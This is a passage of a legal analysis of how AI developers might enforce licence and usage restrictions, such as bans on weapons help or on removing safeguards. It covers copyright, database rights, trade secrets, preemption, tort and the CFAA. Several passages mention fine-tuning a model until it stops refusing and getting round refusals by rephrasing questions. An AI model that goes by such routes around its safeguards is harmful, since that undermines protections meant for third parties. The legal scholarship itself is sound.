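Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy a work, distribute it and make new works based on it. It binds people who never agreed to any terms, even if they don't know that the work has an owner. But American copyright law protects only "original works of authorship" and excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation. Henderson and Lemley think that model weights probably don't qualify as original works of authorship and probably fall under the exclusion.

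One argument against treating a developer as the author of its model's weights is that training a model resembles prompting one. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register material that someone produced only by typing a prompt, because it compares prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist. A user can ask for a poem in the style of Shakespeare, but the machine picks the rhymes and the words. Similarly, a developer chooses the data and the training method, but an algorithm sets the billions of individual weights. Even a developer that wants its model to hold a particular political view has to gather suitable examples and let the algorithm adjust the weights.

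The other problem is that weights are functional. They exist to turn inputs into outputs, and American courts have consistently refused to protect the purely functional parts of software.

Like model weights, compiled software is a long string of numbers that a machine produced and that people can't read. American courts have protected it by copyright since the 1980s, so these traits alone don't rule out copyright in weights. Someone who downloads a set of weights also copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software still carries the programmer's expression because a compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, whereas training doesn't translate anything the developer wrote.

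The leading American case on human authorship does not rule out developers owning copyright in their models' outputs. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges pointed out that the Act refers to authors' lifespans, heirs and nationalities, and treats machines as tools. But they said people can own copyright in works they make with AI, and that the author could be the person who "created, operated, or used" the system. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine. He had not made that argument to the Copyright Office, so the court did not decide it.

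A developer claiming copyright in its weights would need an argument much like the one Thaler raised too late. It would argue that its researchers are the authors, that the training program was their tool, and that it owns the copyright as their employer. The copyright would last for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ended first. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect, because applicants can satisfy it by naming a person. Developers may find it harder to satisfy, because the Copyright Office also asks how much of the expression that person controlled. An American developer would generally have to register its weights before suing, so the Office may have to consider them before any court does.

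The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026. It gave no reasons, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court can still take up human authorship in a later case.

The developer would also have to show that its researchers' choices were creative enough. Researchers decide which data to use and how to filter it, design the network, and often write examples of good answers. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers the argument that this high-level control could amount to authorship, but finds it debatable because the results of training are often unpredictable and impossible to interpret. American copyright has covered photographs since the nineteenth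 century, even though photographers don't place each dot in a picture. But a photographer can usually point to choices that show in the picture, such as the pose or the lighting, while a researcher's choices are much harder to find in the numbers that make up a model.

According to Wolters Kluwer, the functional objection is harder to answer. Under EU law, an expression is not original if its technical function dictates it. A developer could reply that function does not dictate the weights, since training runs with different random starting points can produce different weights that work about equally well. But those differences come from chance, so they are not evidence of anyone's creativity.

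No court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in its own weights. Two European courts considered weights in 2025, but both cases were about other people's works. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright with its latest* reports that a Munich court held OpenAI responsible for reproducing song lyrics, partly because the company chose the training data and controlled the model's structure and what the model memorised. The court was deciding who was responsible for copying, which does not require authorship. Its ruling therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI is the author of its weights, though a developer might cite it as evidence of the control that authorship requires.

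The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image model was an infringing copy. It found that the model and its weights had never stored any copyright work, according to A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal.

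A developer could instead claim that its weights are a compilation of its training data. A selection of other people's works can have its own copyright if the selection is creative enough. Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting whatever is available on the internet qualifies, and they think a copyright in the dataset would probably not extend to a model trained on it. Developers also have a good reason to avoid this argument, since it would help the many copyright owners who are suing them on the theory that models contain copies of their works.

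The software that runs the weights is more likely to have copyright, but a downstream user can simply run them with a different program.

### Works without a human author in the United Kingdom

Under UK law, unlike American law, a computer-generated work can have copyright even though no human wrote it. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. Protection lasts for 50 years from creation.

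According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rule's supporters had in mind material such as statistical data and weather maps, which did not clearly qualify for copyright at the time. Weights are more like a table of statistics than a poem. A developer could argue that its weights are a literary work, which in UK law includes tables, and that it made the arrangements for creating them by organising the training.

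Section 9(3) covers only original works. Since 1988 the courts have come to define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting the author's creative choices, and a work without a human author can hardly meet that test. The UK Government thinks a court would be unlikely to decide that section 9(3) can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. But the Government accepts that no case has settled how the rule works.

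In March 2026 the UK Government proposed removing this protection, while keeping copyright for works that people create with AI's help. It set no timetable, according to Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright and artificial*. In October a committee chair asked a minister which minister and department were now responsible for the subject, and noted that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take (House of Commons letter, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Section 9(3) therefore appears to still be in force, though developers can't count on keeping its protection.

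### The European database right

The EU gives database makers a separate right that requires no creativity, only a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The maker can stop others, including people who have no contract with it, from extracting or reusing a substantial part of those contents. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in changing the database can start a new term. Henderson and Lemley note that the United States has no equivalent.

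Wolters Kluwer argues that this right might cover weights. A database has to be a collection of independent items that people can access individually. Anyone can look up a single weight in a file, but the number means nothing to a human on its own. However, the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly, accepting that a topographical map can be one, and it judges an extracted item's value by its worth to anyone interested in it. Wolters Kluwer's argument still seems generous, since it is hard to think of anyone who would want one weight without the others.

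The investment test is also a problem. In *BHB v William Hill*, the Court of Justice held that only money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. Training seems to create weights. Wolters Kluwer suggests that it could instead be a way of organising information already in the training data. A developer that relied on this argument would again be describing its model as a store of other people's material.

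Even if weights qualify, only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, which excludes American developers such as Meta and NVIDIA. The French company Mistral would be eligible, but the Mistral models that McDuff's team examined in 2025 had no usage restrictions to enforce.

An eligible developer could use the right to enforce its licence conditions against later users who had never accepted the licence. The right would still apply to fine-tuned weights that contained a substantial part of the original.

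### Trade secrets and patents

The weights of a hosted model are probably a trade secret. According to Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, British and European law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Weights on a well-guarded server should meet this test.

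Trade secret law binds people who promised to keep the secret. It can also bind outsiders who know, or ought to know, that the information reached them through theft or a breach of confidence. Suppose an Anthropic employee copied Claude's weights and gave them to a friend who knew they were stolen. Anthropic could sue the friend, even though the friend never agreed to any terms.

Trade secret protection lasts only while the weights stay secret. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this protection, so Meta cannot use it against somebody who downloads Llama 4. A leak can have the same effect. Meta might have had a claim against the first people who knowingly received the leaked Llama weights, but the weights were no longer secret once they had spread across the internet.

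Trade secret law is also poorly suited to protecting outputs. Jenkins doubts that answers available to thousands of customers can be confidential, which makes the law hard to use against companies that distil a model from its outputs.

Patents bind everyone, including people who have never heard of them, usually for up to 20 years. But a patent covers an invention, such as a network design or a training method, not a particular set of weights. Jenkins explains that a developer would probably have to prove that another model's internal design fell within the patent, not just that the two models behaved alike. This would be easier against someone running an exact copy, if the developer had patented the design.

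### A weights file as property

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. A thing in possession is a physical object, such as a car. A thing in action is a right, such as a debt, that its holder can enforce only through legal proceedings. Cryptocurrencies don't fit easily into either category.

The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* provides that a thing can be property even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. In *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, the Law Commission describes a third category that could include crypto-tokens "and potentially other assets". Wilkins explains that the Act, which came into force on 2 December 2025, lets the courts create rules to suit particular digital assets.

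The Act removes one objection to treating a weights file as property, but it does not make the file property. Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) lists the characteristics that English law has traditionally looked for in property, including exclusive control and rivalrousness. A thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's. Bitcoin is rivalrous because you no longer have a coin after you transfer it. A developer keeps its own copy of a weights file however many people download it, so the file is not rivalrous and would probably fail the test.

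Even if a court accepted that a file was property, the developer would own only its own copy, not the copy on a later user's computer.

### Outputs

Developers rarely claim to own what their models produce. In the terms that Henderson and Lemley collected, OpenAI gives users any rights it has in outputs, and Google claims no rights in text generated with its open-weight Gemma models. Anthropic transfers its rights, "if any", to users who comply with its terms. A user who broke those terms by asking Claude to design a weapon might not receive the rights, but this would matter only if Anthropic had any. Henderson and Lemley think the user probably owns the copyright in an output, if anybody does.

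AI outputs can have copyright. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, points out that the popular belief that they never do comes largely from American cases and, if correct, would leave much modern software unprotected, since one report estimates that AI now writes about half of new code. The US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material. A Chinese court held that reposting an AI-generated image infringed copyright, because the person who made the image had determined some of its details through prompts. The UK Government says that the author of a chatbot's answer under section 9(3) will usually be the person who typed the prompt. In all of these cases, the copyright would belong to the user, not the developer.

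Copyright in an output would not help to enforce the weapons condition anyway. Copyright protects the wording of instructions but not the method they describe. A recipient who builds a bomb by following a chatbot's instructions has not copied the text. If they repost it, they might infringe the user's copyright, but the developer would have no claim.

### Which rights could bind each person

Most of these rights control copying, so they matter mainly in the open-weight chain. People below the developer in the hosted chain don't normally receive a copy of the weights, and neither do people who distil a model from its outputs.

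| Person | The developer's exclusive rights that could bind them |
| --- | --- |
| Reseller | Trade secrets, if the developer gives it confidential information or lets it store the weights |
| App maker | Normally none, unless it obtains confidential information |
| End user | Normally none |
| Downloader | Copyright in the weights, if it exists; the database right, if the developer is based in the EU and weights qualify; any relevant patents |
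| Later user | The same rights as for the downloader, with or without notice of the licence |
| Output recipient | Normally none |

Copyright and the database right also vary by country. Under section 9(3), a later user in London might need the developer's permission to copy the weights, while a later user in Boston with the same file might not need permission from anyone.

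## When breaking a restriction infringes copyright, and when copyright law cancels the contract

It is doubtful whether copyright protects model weights. If it does, a developer can bring infringement claims against some people who ignore its usage restrictions, including people who never agreed to them. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on its contracts, which US copyright law may stop it from enforcing.

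### Conditions and covenants

If copyright protects model weights, someone who breaks a condition in the copyright licence may be infringing, because a condition limits the permission to copy. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. A term called a "safety condition" can legally be either a condition or a covenant.

Robert Jacobsen ran a project that made free software for model railway enthusiasts. Its licence let anyone copy, change and distribute the files "provided that" they marked their changes and met other requirements. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included some of these files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of the changes. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract, because the licence was so generous.

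In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit disagreed. The words "provided that" normally create a condition under California law, and these conditions covered modifying and distributing the files, which a copyright owner has the right to control. An owner can permit some modifications and forbid others. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider an injunction. Both sides had admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages for breach of contract, so Jacobsen's terms might have been worthless without copyright.

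Two years later, a case about the online game World of Warcraft showed the limits of this approach. Michael Donnelly wrote a program called Glider that played the early levels automatically, and his company, MDY, sold about 120,000 licences for it. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such bots in its terms. It argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright and that MDY was liable for helping them.

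In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected the copyright claim. Blizzard's terms didn't make a player's permission depend on obeying the ban, and courts prefer to read unclear terms as covenants because losing a permission is a harsh penalty. The court also held that a breach infringes copyright only if it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. It used an earlier case's example of a licence that lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only break the contract, because copyright doesn't cover reading.

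### No weapons development

The ban on weapons development is like the ban on reading a book's last ten pages. Someone who asks a model how to make an explosive does not adapt or distribute the model. The model's developer would therefore have only a contract claim, even if the licence permitted use "provided that" nobody developed weapons.

A developer could reply that running a model always copies it, because a computer has to load the weights into memory, and that a user who asks about explosives against the terms loses permission to make that copy. The Ninth Circuit accepted that players could infringe copyright by loading World of Warcraft into memory. But it refused to treat every breach as infringement, because a software company could then make avoiding any conduct it disliked a condition of the license. It suggested an exception only for users who fail to pay.

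This protects people who have a licence but misuse the software. Someone without permission could infringe just by downloading the weights, however they then used the model.

A developer might therefore try to end the permission of anyone who broke the weapons ban, as NVIDIA's 2025 licence does to users who weaken a guardrail without replacing it. If a licence ended as soon as someone asked for help with a weapon, anyone who ran the model after that would be copying it without permission. Blizzard could also end a player's licence, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether continuing to play afterwards would infringe. A court might well object that automatic termination lets a developer choose what counts as infringement, as Blizzard had tried to do.

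### Do not remove the safeguards

The ban on removing safeguards is much more closely tied to copyright, because removing them by fine-tuning changes the weights, and copyright owners can control adaptations. The Ninth Circuit noted that Blizzard's terms also barred players from making new works based on the game without Blizzard's consent, and that a player who did so would infringe copyright.

Whether breaking a restriction infringes copyright also depends on the licence's wording. Sun Microsystems licensed Microsoft to adapt its software and required the new versions to work with Sun's other programs. A court held that this requirement was a covenant, meaning a contractual promise, because the permission did not expressly depend on it. Breaking it was therefore a breach of contract, not copyright infringement. The same could happen with a licence that lets people modify a model freely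 and separately asks them to promise to keep the safeguards. NVIDIA's clause is stronger because breaking it ends the permission itself.

A user can sometimes defeat a safeguard without adapting the model, for example by rephrasing a refused question or by running downloaded weights without a separate filter program. Neither method changes the weights, so both are probably only breaches of contract.

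Copyright could also support terms requiring people to pass a licence on. Jacobsen's licence required anyone distributing his files to include its terms. If a developer makes the same requirement a condition of distributing its weights, a downloader who uploads them without the licence file may infringe copyright. That would give the developer a reason to demand that the upload be removed, but it would not make a later user's question about explosives an infringement.

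A developer also takes a risk by putting every restriction into one licence. Copyright misuse is a defence against owners who use a copyright to gain control that copyright law does not give them. Henderson and Lemley cite a case in which a court found misuse because a software licence banned competition for 99 years. An owner cannot enforce its copyright while the misuse continues. A developer whose licence bans both removing safeguards and building competing models might therefore lose its copyright claim against someone who removes the safeguards.

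### When the developer has sold a copy

Copyright and patent owners lose some of their control over an item when they sell it, which lawyers call exhaustion. For example, you can resell a novel without asking the publisher. If supplying model weights counted as a sale, the developer would have less control over the copies it supplied.

The printer company Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and not resell them. Impression Products bought used cartridges, refilled them and sold them, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) reports that the US Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), because a sale ends all the owner's patent rights in the item, whatever restrictions the owner tries to attach. The Court accepted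 that Lexmark's contracts might still bind its customers, but Impression Products had no contract with Lexmark, much like someone who bought one of Dunlop's tyres from a dealer.

Rantanen notes that the decision is about sales and leaves open what happens when an owner only licenses a product. Midpage's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* (2017) lists an older case that lets a patent owner sue when a licensee knowingly makes sales that its licence doesn't allow. If a firm were licensed to sell a patented model only with its safeguards on, and knowingly sold it with them off, the patent would still bind its customers.

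American courts look at the terms to decide whether someone owns a copy of a program or is only a licensee. Under the test in *MDY*, a user is a licensee if the copyright owner calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. World of Warcraft players were licensees, partly because they could transfer the game software only to someone who accepted the terms, and had to delete their own copies when they did.

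Open-weight licences often restrict use, but they usually let people pass the model on and keep their own copy. Someone who downloads a model can therefore argue that they own the copy on their computer. US law lets the owner of a copy of a computer program load it into memory to run it, but a court would first have to decide that weights are a computer program.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gives less weight to what the supplier calls the deal. Oracle's customers downloaded its software and paid a fee to use it for an unlimited time, and UsedSoft bought and resold their licences. In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the CJEU held that Oracle had sold the copies, because it had granted permanent use for a fee that matched their economic value. Later buyers could lawfully download and run the software, as long as the seller made their own copy unusable. *Usedsoft Gmbh v Oracle International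 Corp* quotes the court's reasoning that suppliers could otherwise escape the rule just by calling a sale a "license". In 2019 the court refused to extend this approach to e-books, so whether weights are a program could matter here too.

Under *UsedSoft*, a company that pays once for a permanent copy of a model to run on its own computers may well have bought that copy. A free download does not count as a sale under that test because nobody pays for it. Customers of a hosted model receive no copy, so the developer has not sold them one.

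Even a sale would barely help the later user in the open-weight chain, because exhaustion applies only to the copy the developer sold, and the later user has a different copy. Buying a copy also does not give the downloader a right to publish an altered version.

### How copyright law can cancel a contract

If weights have no copyright, a developer can still sue people who accepted its terms, unless the claim is preempted. Under preemption, US federal law displaces a state-law claim that duplicates or obstructs it. Contract law is state law and copyright law is federal, so a contract that restricts copying may be unenforceable.

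Under express preemption, Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim that concerns the kind of material copyright deals with and enforces a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. A court can also reject a claim because it would obstruct the Act's purposes, which is called conflict preemption.

Section 301 can cover material that has no copyright. Courts have applied it to facts and other things that copyright deliberately leaves free, because otherwise a company could use a contract to recreate a monopoly that Congress had refused to grant. But the Eleventh Circuit once held that ideas are outside copyright's subject matter, so section 301 did not displace a claim about them. Henderson and Lemley hope that other courts will ignore this decision. If courts followed it, a developer might have a better chance of enforcing its contract by arguing that its weights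 are only a method, although that argument would defeat any copyright claim.

Deciding whether the rights are equivalent is usually harder. Courts look for an "extra element" that makes the claim different in kind from an infringement claim, and they disagree about whether a promise is enough.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that copyright law did not cancel ProCD's contract terms. ProCD sold a telephone directory on disc under terms that banned commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg used its listings in a commercial product. Perkins Coie explains that the court let ProCD enforce its terms because copyright is a right against the world, while a contract affects only the people who make it. Many courts have followed this reasoning.

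*ProCD* helps a developer only against people who accepted the developer's terms. If a court held that those terms bound everyone who came across the model, the terms would look much more like a copyright, and the Seventh Circuit's reason for enforcing such terms would no longer apply.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, takes a stricter view. The website Genius published song lyrics that its users had transcribed. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the court held that the Copyright Act displaced the claim even if Google had agreed to the terms, because Genius was trying to control copying and adaptation, which are already exclusive rights under the Act.

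The court did not publish *ML Genius* as a binding precedent. But Perkins Coie's *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage* notes that the court had already taken this minority approach in *Universal Instruments*. In that case, the court rejected a contract claim that would have enforced the right to make adaptations, even though the parties had a contract with each other.

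*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) relied on conflict preemption instead. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, the scraping company that Meta had also sued, for collecting and selling public posts. X's users owned those posts and had given X permission to display them publicly. Judge Alsup, in the Northern District of California, held that X was trying to create a private copyright system. Its terms would let it exclude people from material it did not own, override fair use (a defence that permits some copying without permission), and restrict the use of material, such as user names, that Congress had left free.

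Alsup distinguished X's terms from an individually negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies. X had imposed standard terms on hundreds of millions of people, which came close to changing the rights of everyone. AI developers also use standard terms for huge numbers of people. The law professor Guy Rub welcomed the decision in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, partly because it avoided a line of Ninth Circuit cases that had refused to apply express preemption to contracts. However, it is a trial court's ruling, so other judges do not have to follow it.

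### Safety conditions and bans on competing models

Henderson and Lemley think that safety conditions are more likely to survive preemption than bans on using outputs to train competing models. They see distillation as almost the same as *ML Genius*, because a developer that probably owns no copyright in its model's outputs is trying to control how people copy them and what they make from them. Such a ban also raises all of Alsup's objections, and it looks particularly unfair when the developer claims fair use for its own training on other people's work.

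A developer that bans writing malicious code can say that it objects to the danger, not the copying, and a court may accept this as the extra element. Henderson and Lemley compare this to a case in which the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers in an advertising campaign and sold copies of the shirts they wore in it. The surfers' claim survived preemption because Abercrombie had done more than republish the photograph.

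Conflict preemption is a greater threat to safety conditions, because these conditions also let a developer control something it may not own. But Alsup accepted that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws, which protect a different interest. Henderson and Lemley think safety conditions should survive for a similar reason, unless a developer is using them to disguise a commercial restriction. They expect policy to influence judges heavily, so the outcome is hard to predict.

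Their view fits the weapons condition better than the ban on removing safeguards. The weapons condition has nothing to do with copying, so it cannot support an infringement claim, but this should help it survive express preemption. The ban on removing safeguards restricts adaptation, so it supports an infringement claim if copyright protects the weights, but it also resembles the right that the Second Circuit refused to enforce in *Universal Instruments*. The Fifth Circuit has also held that copyright law displaced a state law that enforced contractual bans on decompiling software (converting it back into a form that people can study).

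### Reddit v. Anthropic

AI developers have a reason not to argue too strongly for their own terms. Many train models on data from websites whose terms forbid scraping, and preemption is a useful defence when those websites sue. Reddit sued Anthropic in California state court for taking users' posts without permission, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court by arguing that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims.

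In March 2026 the Northern District of California rejected that argument and sent the case back to state court, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) reports that Judge Thompson found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, and cited an alleged 100,000 visits by its bots. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) interprets the decision as a warning that preemption may not protect AI companies from such claims. The same court decided *X Corp.*, so judges in one district have taken quite different views.

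After the ruling, Anthropic told the state court in June that Reddit was trying to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those under the Copyright Act, according to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that the two companies argued the point before a San Francisco judge in August. If Anthropic wins, it may find it harder to enforce its own ban on training other models with Claude's outputs.

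### Contracts over unprotected material in Europe

European law has reached almost the opposite result for databases. PR Aviation ran a website that compared the prices of cheap flights, using data from Ryanair's site. Ryanair's terms, which visitors had to accept by ticking a box, banned automated collection of its data for commercial purposes. EU law gives lawful users of a protected database some rights that a contract cannot take away. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that these rights do not apply to a database protected by neither copyright nor the separate database right. EU database law therefore did not stop Ryanair from restricting the use of its database by contract, though national law still might.

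An owner of unprotected data may therefore have more freedom to restrict its use by contract than the owner of a protected database. If weights are an unprotected database, a European developer could rely on *Ryanair* in arguing that its licence restrictions bind a downloader who accepted them, but not a later user who accepted nothing.

### A fine-tuner who strips the safeguards

Suppose an American programmer downloads an open-weight model after clicking to accept its licence. The licence lets her modify and share the model "provided that" its safeguards stay in place. She fine-tunes it until it stops refusing harmful requests, then uploads the result without the licence file. A student downloads her version and asks it how to make an explosive.

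If copyright protects the weights, the programmer has probably infringed it. Like Katzer's company, she adapted and distributed the work in a way the permission did not cover. She could argue fair use, and would have a better case if she had removed the safeguards to do research and kept the result to herself. The developer could seek an injunction and, under US law, damages of up to $150,000 per work without proving its losses. It could also send a takedown notice to the site that hosts her upload.

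The student has probably infringed too, by downloading an unauthorised copy, even though he never saw the licence. The copyright claim is based on the download, not on his question about explosives, so the developer could have sued him even if he had asked something harmless.

If the weights have no copyright, the programmer has still broken a promise, but whether the developer can enforce it may depend on where it sues. A federal court in Chicago would probably follow *ProCD* and enforce the licence. In New York, she could argue that the developer was trying to control adaptations, as in *Universal Instruments*. The developer would answer that safety is an extra element. But the Second Circuit has held that requiring proof of a defendant's awareness or intent does not change the nature of a claim, and it might say the same about the purpose of a licence term. In California, she could rely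 on *X Corp.*, and the developer could reply that, unlike X, it was not protecting a data-selling business.

Even if the developer won, it might not gain much. It gave the model away, so it would struggle to prove a financial loss, and an order to remove the upload would not affect existing copies. The developer would have no claim against the student for breach of contract, because he had made no promise, or for infringement, because he had copied nothing that it owned.

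## Claims against outsiders who help break the terms

A person who has no contract with a developer and copies nothing the developer owns may still be liable to it for a tort, which is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. One tort covers people who get someone else to break a contract. Another, along with some American statutes, covers people who enter or disrupt a computer system without permission.

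### Inducing a breach of contract

Johanna Wagner, a German opera singer, agreed to perform for three months at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre and nowhere else. Frederick Gye, who ran a rival opera house, offered her more money and persuaded her to break the agreement. Gye had no contract with Lumley, but in *Lumley v Gye* (1853) the Court of Queen's Bench held, with one judge dissenting, that Lumley could sue him. Earlier claims had mostly been against people who lured away servants, and the majority extended the rule to contracts like Wagner's. Gye won the trial that followed because the jury accepted that he had thought she was free to leave.

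In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords explained that the outsider is liable as an accessory to somebody else's breach. If Anthropic sued an outsider in England, it would have to prove that:

- a customer had a valid contract with Anthropic and broke it
- the outsider persuaded, encouraged or helped the customer to do so
- the outsider knew that this would break the contract
- the outsider intended the breach, either for its own sake or as a means to something else
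- Anthropic suffered loss

American courts require much the same proof. In California, the claimant must prove a valid contract, the outsider's knowledge of it, an intentional act designed to cause a breach or disruption, an actual breach or disruption, and resulting loss.

English law requires the outsider to know that they are helping to break a contract. In one of the appeals that the Lords decided with *OBG*, two employees of a property company had diverted a development to a venture of their own, and a man named De Winter financed it. He knew they might have a conflict of interest and asked them about it. They told him, falsely, that their employer had turned the site down. He was not liable, because he honestly believed them. Someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids finding out is not protected.

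An honest mistake about the law can also be a defence in England. In *Allen v Dodd* (2020), an accountancy firm hired a rival's employee after lawyers advised that the restrictions in his old contract were probably unenforceable. The advice was wrong, but the Court of Appeal held that the firm was not liable. A company that encouraged a customer to break an AI developer's terms could make the same argument if its lawyers had advised that the terms were probably unenforceable, as many lawyers honestly could. But under the *Restatement*, the standard American summary of tort law, an outsider who knows the facts that make a contract binding can be liable despite misunderstanding their legal effect.

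California is also less strict about intention. An outsider there can be liable if they knew that a breach was substantially certain to follow, whereas under *OBG* foreseeing a breach is not enough. But if a party can end the contract at will, as with many AI accounts, the outsider must also have done something independently wrongful, such as fraud. The California Supreme Court added this requirement in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), where Biogen had allegedly persuaded a company to end its contract. It may therefore not protect someone who encourages a customer to break the terms while keeping the account.

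### A duty owed by everyone

In Hohfeld's terms, Lumley had a paucital right that Wagner sing only for him, because she alone had promised it. He also had a multital right that nobody persuade her to break that promise, because everyone, including Gye, owed him a duty not to.

This duty is much narrower than the promise it protects. Gye was not bound by the singer's promise to Lumley, and he could hire any singer who was free to work for him. Similarly, a person with no Anthropic contract does not have to follow Anthropic's usage policy, but must not get a customer to break it.

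Suppose a man without a Claude account pays a friend who has one to design a weapon with Claude. If he knows that the friend's contract forbids this, he has probably induced a breach. The same is true of someone who pays a programmer to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, knowing that she accepted a licence that forbids it. A later user who finds the stripped copy online did not induce the breach, even if he knows about it, because the programmer had already broken her promise.

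The liability of someone who publishes a general method for defeating safeguards is less clear. In *CBS v Amstrad* (1988), record companies complained that Amstrad's twin-deck tape recorders encouraged people to copy music. The House of Lords held that selling the machines did not make Amstrad responsible for what buyers did with them. That was a copyright case, but a court might reason similarly about a guide that anyone can read and choose not to follow.

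The contract must also be valid, so an outsider can use any weakness in the developer's terms as a defence. The ban on training competing models is the most open to challenge. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by Variant, a venture capital firm that invests in technology it expects distillation to affect, suggests that competition law might make the ban unenforceable. It adds that this would be hard to show against one developer among many. Jenkins thinks it is debatable whether European consumer law would treat Anthropic's restrictions as unfair terms. A court is unlikely to reject a ban on weapons development on either ground, but Anthropic would struggle to prove that a breach caused it a loss, since any injuries would be to other people.

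In the United States, copyright law may also displace the claim. Henderson and Lemley report that courts in generative AI cases have dismissed claims for a related tort, interference with economic advantage, because they duplicated copyright. The risk is greatest in New York, where the Second Circuit does not count knowledge or intention as an extra element that distinguishes a claim from copyright infringement. But Variant notes that the federal judge in Reddit's case against Anthropic found an extra element in every claim, including the one for interference.

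### Unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking statute, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. Some victims can also sue, and their claim does not depend on a contract. For years companies brought such claims against people who had merely broken a website's terms, arguing that a user who did something the terms prohibited had exceeded authorised access.

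The Supreme Court largely ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that his department allowed him to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to look up licence plates and his improper reason made no difference. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written rule can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

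An account holder who asks Claude about weapons is in much the same position as Van Buren, because Anthropic lets the account holder send questions and objects only to this one. Some scholars have argued that a person who gets round a model's trained refusals gains unauthorised access to a closed part of the model. Henderson and Lemley consider this a stretch. Someone who gets an answer by rephrasing a question as a classroom exercise has not bypassed a password or any other barrier in the code. The argument is weaker still for downloaded weights, because the developer has already handed over the whole model.

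A company has a stronger claim against someone it has already shut out. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, logging in to Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and continued. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that this was unauthorised access, though it also said that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself. Variant concludes that a developer has a good case against someone who keeps opening fake accounts after a ban.

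A developer that sues under the CFAA usually also has to show at least $5,000 of "loss". Courts disagree about what counts. Some accept the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening a system's defences, while others require harm to the computers themselves. The value of the answers taken may not count.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also criminalises unauthorised access, but it gives the victim no express right to sue.

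### Circumvention and trespass

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Meta used to send takedown notices over Llama, also prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. This is of little help to a developer that owns no copyright in its weights or outputs, but the developer might be able to rely on its copyright in the ordinary software behind its app.

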